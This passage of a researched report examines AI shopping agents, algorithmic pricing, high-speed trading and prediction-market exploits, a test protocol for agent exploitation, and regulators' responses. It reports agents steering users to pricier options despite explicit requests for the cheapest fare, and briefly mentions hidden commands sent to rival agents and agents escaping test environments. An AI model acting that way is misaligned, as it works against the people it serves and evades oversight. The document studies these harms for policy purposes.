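A buyer's agent can reveal its principal's spending limit even without making an offer. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a buyer's AI agent discuss wireless headphones with a seller's agent for up to four turns. In half of the conversations, the buyer's agent had a confidential budget between $50 and $500. In the rest, it had only a description of its principal, such as a graduate student or a consultant who travels a lot, written to suggest one of the same amounts. Another model then read the conversation and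 estimated the most the buyer would pay.

| What the buyer's agent was given | Rise in the estimate for each extra $100 | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the person, no budget | $100 | $48 |
| Confidential budget, no description | $21 | $92 |

Over 720 trials, the description revealed far more than the number did. Deleting references to the person's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversation hardly helped, because the estimate still rose by $93 for each extra $100. The agent revealed the buyer through how it shopped, including the features it asked about and the weight it gave to a small price difference. This broke no instruction, since a good representative is supposed to shop in a way that suits its principal.

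No seller in this experiment used the estimates to set a price, and an average error of $48 would make that risky. A seller that tried to charge $148 to someone willing to pay $100 would lose the sale. Real people are also less predictable than the profiles, since two consultants may value the same headphones very differently. But a seller needs only a rough ranking of its customers to decide which of them to offer a discount.

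The buyer's own agent may also use this information against the buyer. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 models access to fictional users' profiles or emails and asked them to recommend flights, health insurance or graduate programmes. All users had the same 200 options at the same prices. When users made identical requests, eight models systematically recommended more expensive options to the wealthier ones. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest gaps, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. In one case, a user asked for the most affordable fare to Chicago. The agent found a $91 ticket when it had no personal data, but recommended a $601 business-class seat after reading three emails about the user's finances.

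A more expensive recommendation is not always worse, since a richer traveller may well prefer a better seat. But some agents kept steering users towards more expensive options even when the user had explicitly asked for the cheapest, which is much harder to excuse. Hiding financial information mostly solved the problem, and on flights it reduced gaps of between $92 and $198 to $17 or less. Hiding only employment information made GPT-5.5's insurance gap 40% larger, because the model relied more on the remaining financial clues.

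Comparing prices for the same item would not detect any of this, because each flight cost the same for everyone. The airline earns more from the $601 ticket, but it would be wrong to blame it, because the experiment had no seller's agent.

### When software sets the price

German petrol stations offer some of the best evidence on automated pricing because they sell nearly the same product and their prices are public. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for abrupt changes in each station's pricing as a sign of adoption. Most of the changes they found occurred around the time the software spread. A station might adopt software because its local market is changing, which would distort a simple before-and-after comparison. Assad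 and colleagues therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters to predict adoption by the station.

Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software. In the working-paper version, Assad put the increase at 9% for stations with competitors and 28% in two-station markets where both stations had adopted it. If the invented seller's margin of $20 rose by 28%, its price would go from $80 to $85.60.

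If the software had worked by judging more accurately what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. They did not, so weaker competition is a more likely explanation. Margins rose when both of two competing stations used the software, but not when only one did. Testing only whether a strong seller beats a weak one would therefore miss the harm to drivers.

Unequal technology can raise prices as well. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) recorded about 3.6 million hourly prices of allergy medicines at five large American online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. Two retailers could change a price within an hour, one changed prices once a day, and two changed them once a week, early on Sunday. When a weekly retailer changed a price, the fast ones became more likely to change theirs over the next few days.

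The retailer that repriced daily charged about 10% more than the fastest retailer for the same products, and those that repriced weekly charged about 30% more. Brown and MacKay argue that the fast retailers' speed can raise every retailer's prices, even without any agreement between them. Suppose a slow shop considers cutting a price from $20 to $19. If it knows that a fast rival will respond with $18.50, the cut will win few customers, so the shop stays at $20. The rival can then charge $19 and still be the cheapest.

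Brown and MacKay fitted a model of this competition to their data and compared it with one in which all five retailers set prices simultaneously. By this comparison, the algorithms raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and reduced consumer surplus by 4%. Unlike the recorded price gaps, these figures depend on the model. The gaps may also have other causes, such as lower costs at the fast retailers. Using the slow retailers' prices as a competitive benchmark would also be a mistake, because their fast rivals' technology has already pushed those prices up.

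### Fast traders and trading bots

On stock exchanges, a capability gap can be a speed advantage of a few millionths of a second. A trader who offers to sell a share at a fixed price has to cancel the offer when news raises the share's value. If a faster trader accepts first, the seller loses the difference between the offered price and the new value. This is called latency arbitrage.

Ordinary trading records show only who won such a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses messages sent to the London Stock Exchange, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. Each share in the FTSE 100 index had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and accounted for about 20% of trading volume.

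The average race was worth only about half the smallest possible price change. Spread over all trading, latency arbitrage cost about 0.5 basis points, or $5 on a trade of $100,000. Few investors would notice, but the researchers put the total at about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They also estimated that market rules that eliminated these races would reduce what investors pay to trade immediately, known as the cost of liquidity, by 17%.

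Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both wins and losses, so in most races the loser was also a very fast trader. Slower investors pay indirectly, because traders who expect to lose some races offer everyone worse prices. The winner of a race doesn't lie or break any rules, so the process condition gives little reason to call the win exploitation. But being a few millionths of a second faster adds almost nothing to the surplus, so nearly all of the winner's gain is a transfer.

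Bots also trade on Polymarket, where people bet on future events by buying tokens that pay $1 if an outcome occurs. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that participants trade with one another, not against the platform, so one trader's profit is largely another's loss. If "yes" costs 45 cents and "no" costs 50, a bot can buy both for 95 cents and be sure of $1. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) describes such arbitrage as a corrective force because it pushes prices back into line. The 5 cents comes from people who sold too cheaply, but anyone who uses the prices as forecasts benefits from the correction.

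Other gains come from a defect in the market. Polymarket matches orders on its own system and then settles them on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. A trader can make the settlement fail after the match. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (2026) describes an account that placed orders just before the end of five-minute bets on cryptocurrency prices, then let the winning trades settle and cancelled the losing ones. The account won 286 of the 287 positions it let settle.

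A high win rate alone is weak evidence of exploitation, because someone who buys near-certain outcomes for 99.7 cents can win 99.7% of the time and earn nothing. The cancellations are better evidence, because whoever took the other side could lose the bet but could not collect if they won. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* counts 120 such attacks by this account in 360 markets.

Some of the victims were bots. In a market on women's speed skating, one trader used ten accounts to post fake arbitrage opportunities, which lured a bot into building a position. The bot could presumably spot mispriced bets faster than any person, and that ability made it easy to trap. Its purchases would look like ordinary arbitrage in a list of completed trades, because the trades that were supposed to make them safe never settled.

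## How should a test for exploitation be designed, and who could run it?

A researcher who sets up the deals can choose which agent each side gets and record information that market data usually lack, such as reservation prices, refused offers and failed negotiations.

### A test protocol

1. Fix the seller's cost, the buyer's valuation and both outside options, and write down which agent knows what. Include some sales with no profitable deal, such as a cost of $60 and a valuation of $50, so that an agent that agrees to everything scores badly.
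2. Assign the models at random and give both sides equally careful instructions. Measure the capability gap beforehand, in other negotiations with other counterparties.
3. Have every model play both buyer and seller.
4. Include pairs of equal strength, both strong and weak.
5. Count every negotiation, and give each side its outside option when the talks fail.
6. Report the total surplus separately from its division.
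7. Keep the transcripts. Before the test, list the tactics that count as unfair, such as inventing a bidder or sending hidden commands to the other model, and then record how often each one occurs.
8. Calculate the exploitation index against several benchmarks, and choose the main one before seeing any results.

Suppose a researcher runs the invented sale 100 times for each pairing of a strong and a weak model, with these hypothetical results:

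| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Deals | Average price | Surplus per negotiation | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 90 | $86 | $36.00 | $23.40 | $12.60 |
| Weak | Weak | 80 | $78 | $32.00 | $14.40 | $17.60 |
| Strong | Weak | 75 | $92 | $30.00 | $24.00 | $6.00 |
| Weak | Strong | 90 | $74 | $36.00 | $12.60 | $23.40 |

If a buyer's agent runs on the weak model and the seller switches from the weak model to the strong one, the seller gains $9.60 per negotiation and the buyer loses $11.60. The $2 difference is surplus lost because more negotiations fail.

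Swapping the roles also solves part of the benchmark problem. As before, the strong seller's index is +15 with two strong agents as the baseline and +35 with two weak ones. The strong buyer's index is +30 and +10. The choice of baseline moves each figure by 20 points, yet the average over both roles is 22.5 either way. For any benchmark price *b*, the average is

½ × [(92 − *b*)/40 + (*b* − 74)/40] = (92 − 74)/80 = 22.5%

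and *b* cancels out. The same thing happens with real data. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, GPT-5.2's advantage over GPT-5-mini averages about 8.6 points against either baseline. A researcher can therefore measure how much a stronger model gains from its strength without first deciding what is fair, provided that the same benchmark price applies whichever side has the stronger agent. But a shopper is nearly always the buyer, and judging what a shopper lost still requires a benchmark.

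### How many deals are enough?

Two groups of deals will differ a little by chance even if the models are equally good. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance, called the power of the test, of detecting one that does. The number of deals needed in each group is then

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*²/*d*²

where *d* is the difference to detect and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results spread around their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If surplus shares have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 2 × 7.84 × 625/25 = 392 deals per group.

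| Difference to detect | In the invented sale | Deals per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | $1 | 1,568 |
| 5 points | $2 | 392 |
| 10 points | $4 | 98 |
| 15 points | $6 | 44 |

These figures count completed deals, so if a quarter of negotiations fail, reaching 392 deals takes about 523 negotiations. Swapping the roles creates four groups, because a strong or a weak agent can be either buyer or seller. Measuring the average effect of strength across both roles takes 196 deals in each group. Measuring it separately for buyers and sellers takes 392 in each, and detecting a 5-point difference in the effect between the roles takes 784 in each, or 3,136 in total. Several studies have reported that weak sellers lose more than weak buyers, and establishing this requires the largest of these samples.

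Testing both models on the same items saves a lot of this work. If an item that sells well through one model also tends to sell well through the other, with a correlation of 0.5, 196 matched pairs can replace two separate groups of 392 each.

The formula assumes that the deals are independent, and deals within one market are not. When one agent buys a lamp, nobody else can. A low price early in the week can become the number that everyone quotes later, and buyers who have spent their budgets stop competing for what is left. If a researcher gives everyone in a market the same model, and then compares whole markets, the required number of deals grows by a factor of

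1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of deals per market and *r* is the fraction of the variation that comes from differences between markets. With 200 deals per market, about as many as in Project Deal, and an *r* of only 0.05, the factor is almost 11. Each group then needs about 4,290 deals, or 22 markets.

A test that mixes strong and weak agents within each market needs far fewer deals than one that compares whole markets, because anything that affects everyone in a market cancels out. But in a mixed market, as in Project Deal, a strong agent's extra purchase may be one that a weak agent missed, so the results show only how the agents do relative to each other. To find out whether people would be better off if everyone had the stronger agent, researchers have to compare whole markets.

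### Rankings that change with the game

Running one sale 392 times has a similar weakness, because it gives a precise answer about that sale and says little about others. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, show how much this can matter. They repeated a benchmark from 2024 in which six parties negotiate five issues of a building project. Each party has a secret score for every option and a minimum total it will accept. A deal succeeds if at least five of the six get their minimum, including two parties with a veto. Each model played each game 20 times:

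| Game | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base game | 55% | 80% | 85% |
| Same scores, different story | 55% | 60% | 95% |
| Game 1 | 35% | 25% | 80% |
| Game 2 | 15% | 40% | 30% |
| Game 3 | 55% | 0% | 80% |

Mistral-Small nearly matched Qwen in the base game but never succeeded in game 3. It beat GPT-4o mini by 25 points in the base game and trailed it by 55 in game 3. Some of the reversals, such as Mistral's lead over Qwen in game 2, could be chance, since with 20 runs a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. But chance can't plausibly explain the 80-point swing between Mistral and GPT-4o mini.

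Averaged over the five games, Qwen's success rate is 33 points higher than Mistral's. That lead would be five standard errors if the 100 runs per model were independent trials, but someone choosing a model for a sixth game should treat the five games as the sample. This gives a rough 95% range from −12 to +78 points, and even that range understates the uncertainty, because two of the games have identical scores. A test for exploitation should therefore use many different sales with a few runs each.

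Results also depend on the prompt. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues switched four parts of the instructions on and off, such as asking the agent to plan ahead or to work out the others' preferences. Across the 16 combinations, GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65% and Qwen's from 80% to 95%. Qwen was always ahead, but its lead ranged from 20 to 85 percentage points.

The order does change if success means that all six parties get their minimum. GPT-4o mini then matched or beat Qwen in all 16 combinations, averaging about 8% against Qwen's 2%. The main measure allows a group to succeed at one member's expense, which is the outcome a study of exploitation needs to detect. The benchmark counts deals reached and does not compare the surplus shares of strong and weak agents, so it is evidence about the reliability of rankings, not about exploitation.

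The replication also found faults that could spoil the seventh step of the protocol. The original software sometimes published an agent's confidential notes when the agent made a formatting mistake, which caused most of the apparent leaks of secret scores in the new runs. A researcher who saw only the totals might have concluded that the models were careless or deceptive.

### Test buyers in real markets

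Outside the lab, nobody holds all the information the protocol needs. The company that runs the buyer's agent has the buyer's instructions and spending limit. The seller knows its costs, and the marketplace has the offers and the final price. A developer such as Anthropic can rerun a sale with different models, but it has a commercial interest in the result. Academics are more independent and can pay for access to the same models, but they usually can't see real customers' logs.

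A regulator could avoid much of this problem by using fictitious buyers. It would send them in pairs to the same sellers, with the same item, price limit, instructions and delivery area, and give one of each pair a weak agent and the other a strong one. Groundwork Collaborative's volunteers did something similar when they filled identical grocery carts at the same moment. Haggling takes longer than reading a price, so the regulator should also randomise which buyer goes first, in case the seller's agent uses what it learns from one conversation in the next.

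If buyers with weak agents pay $92 and buyers with strong agents pay $86, and prices vary as in the sample-size example, 44 purchases per group would be enough, or about $7,800 worth of goods in total. The regulator would have to spread the purchases over many days and sellers to keep them close to independent. It would need more purchases if it wanted a verdict on each seller.

A $6 gap could arise because the weak agent bargains badly or because the seller charges more to anyone using that model. To tell which, the regulator could add test buyers whose strong agents present themselves as the weak model. If these buyers also pay $92, the seller is charging more because it believes it is dealing with the weak model. If they pay $86, the gap comes from the weak agent's bargaining.

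The regulator can't learn the seller's cost from test buyers, so it can report the gap in dollars but not as a share of the surplus. Sellers may also recognise new accounts with no purchase history and treat them differently. The regulator's staff would probably write better instructions than most shoppers do, so the test would measure the model's effect well but would be a poor guide to what ordinary people lose.

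Answering that second question requires real logs, which contain sensitive information about both buyers and sellers. A buyer's log can include income, health and family details, as well as the most the buyer would pay, which a seller would like to know. Removing names and jobs isn't enough, since Alavi and Nozari could still estimate budgets from how an agent shopped. Sellers have legitimate secrets too, and publishing their costs and bargaining instructions could help rivals coordinate prices. A workable compromise is for firms to keep the logs, run the regulator's calculations on them and release only averages for large groups. The regulator would then need the power to check that the firms hadn't left out unfavorable cases.

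### What the authorities have said

In 2026, British, American and European authorities mostly applied or extended general consumer law. Their statements cover honesty and responsibility more than unequal bargaining.

*Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), published in March by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and may steer people towards products that suit them less but are more profitable for a business. This warning is about disloyal agents, whereas a loyal agent that bargains badly is closer to the report's warning about errors. The report doesn't discuss deals between agents of unequal ability. It says that an agent that steers, pressures or misleads consumers against their economic interests is probably already breaking the law.

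The CMA's guidance makes a business as responsible for its AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, explains that since April 2025 the CMA has been able to investigate suspected breaches, order redress and fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), communications regulator Ofcom and data protection regulator have also joined in. With the CMA, they form the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. In November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what it expects of firms that launch these agents. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint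 that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". A week later the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addressed technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

In the United States, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that it was not the time for new laws and that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, infers that companies will need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they gave the agent and what limits applied. Such a log would show that an agent had spent $105 against a $100 limit, but to show whether $92 was a bad price, it would also have to record refused offers, failed talks and the model on each side. The FTC's reported investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic concerns safety controls, data handling and agents that escaped their test environments, not bargaining.

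The European Union may go further on pricing with a proposed Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) announced on 11 November. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) notes that the Commission can't enforce the existing consumer rules directly. The package would let it investigate large cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Parliament and the member states still have to agree.

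The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a proposed ban on personalised pricing based on profiling that is reasonably likely to cause harm. The ban applies only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable, and traders don't have to collect extra data to find out. A healthy adult with a weak agent would probably not count as vulnerable, because the proposal's wording, like the German Civil Code's, concerns the person's own judgement. The proposal would also ban online interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers. Courts would probably have to settle whether a hidden command addressed to a consumer's software manipulates the consumer.

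### Remedies and their weaknesses

Disclosure is the mildest proposal. The CMA wants businesses to be open about their systems' strengths and limitations. For a shopping agent, that could include its average surplus share in a standard test. A single score could mislead people badly if rankings change from game to game as much as they did in the replication. Developers would also train their agents for whichever sales the test included. If sellers could see the score, it would also help them find the weakest buyers. Better information might not help buyers as a group either. In the hypothetical test, when both sides move from the weak model to the strong one, the total surplus rises by $4 per negotiation but the buyer's gain falls from $17.60 to $12.60.

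A minimum standard of representation, comparable to a stockbroker's licence, would work best for failures that everyone can recognise, namely an agent exceeding its limit, revealing it, or obeying commands from the other side. A regulator would need only about 300 independent trials without such a failure to be 95% confident that an agent's failure rate in similar sales is below 1%. But a minimum standard doesn't close the gap between agents, and an agent that passes every check can still pay $92. A demanding standard could also remove free or cheap agents that do some good. A buyer who gains $8 through a poor negotiator would be worse off with no agent if they then never found the item.

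Fixed prices would make bargaining skill irrelevant, at least for a buyer who has already chosen a shop, but they can hurt the people they are meant to protect. In the earlier example with two groups of ten buyers, the most profitable single price was $100, which shut out half the buyers. This objection is weaker where shops compete closely, because a rival would undercut that price.

Mediated trading keeps prices flexible. A neutral program could set the price halfway between the limits that the two agents report, which gives $80 in the invented sale if both are honest. But an agent can gain by misreporting its limit, and a capable agent will do this better. If the seller's agent claims a limit of $90 and a naive buyer's agent truthfully reports $100, the price is $95, which is worse for the buyer than the original $92. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out a complete fix when both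 limits are private.

A duty on the stronger agent to hold back would be hard to follow, because an agent often can't tell whether it is the stronger one. The duty would also give buyers a reason to send agents that look weak, and sellers less reason to invest in better ones, including those that create surplus. Rules about conduct avoid these problems because they can apply to everyone. A ban on invented bidders, hidden commands and the deliberate use of known defects doesn't require ranking agents or agreeing on a fair price. That makes it the most promising legal remedy, although it wouldn't help a buyer whose agent is merely impatient. Enforcement would also depend on transcripts, and a firm that expected an investigation might prefer not to keep them.

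The remaining option is to let developers compete to offer better agents. The CMA considers "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" wrong for the UK because it could hold back innovation, and an agent that saves its users money has an obvious selling point. The main weakness is that people switch only if they notice a loss, and Project Deal's participants mostly didn't seem to. Switching may also be difficult for those who do notice, as the CMA warns that people may find it hard to move their data, preferences or an agent's memory to another provider. If rebuilding those would take an evening, saving $6 on an occasional purchase may not be worth the effort.
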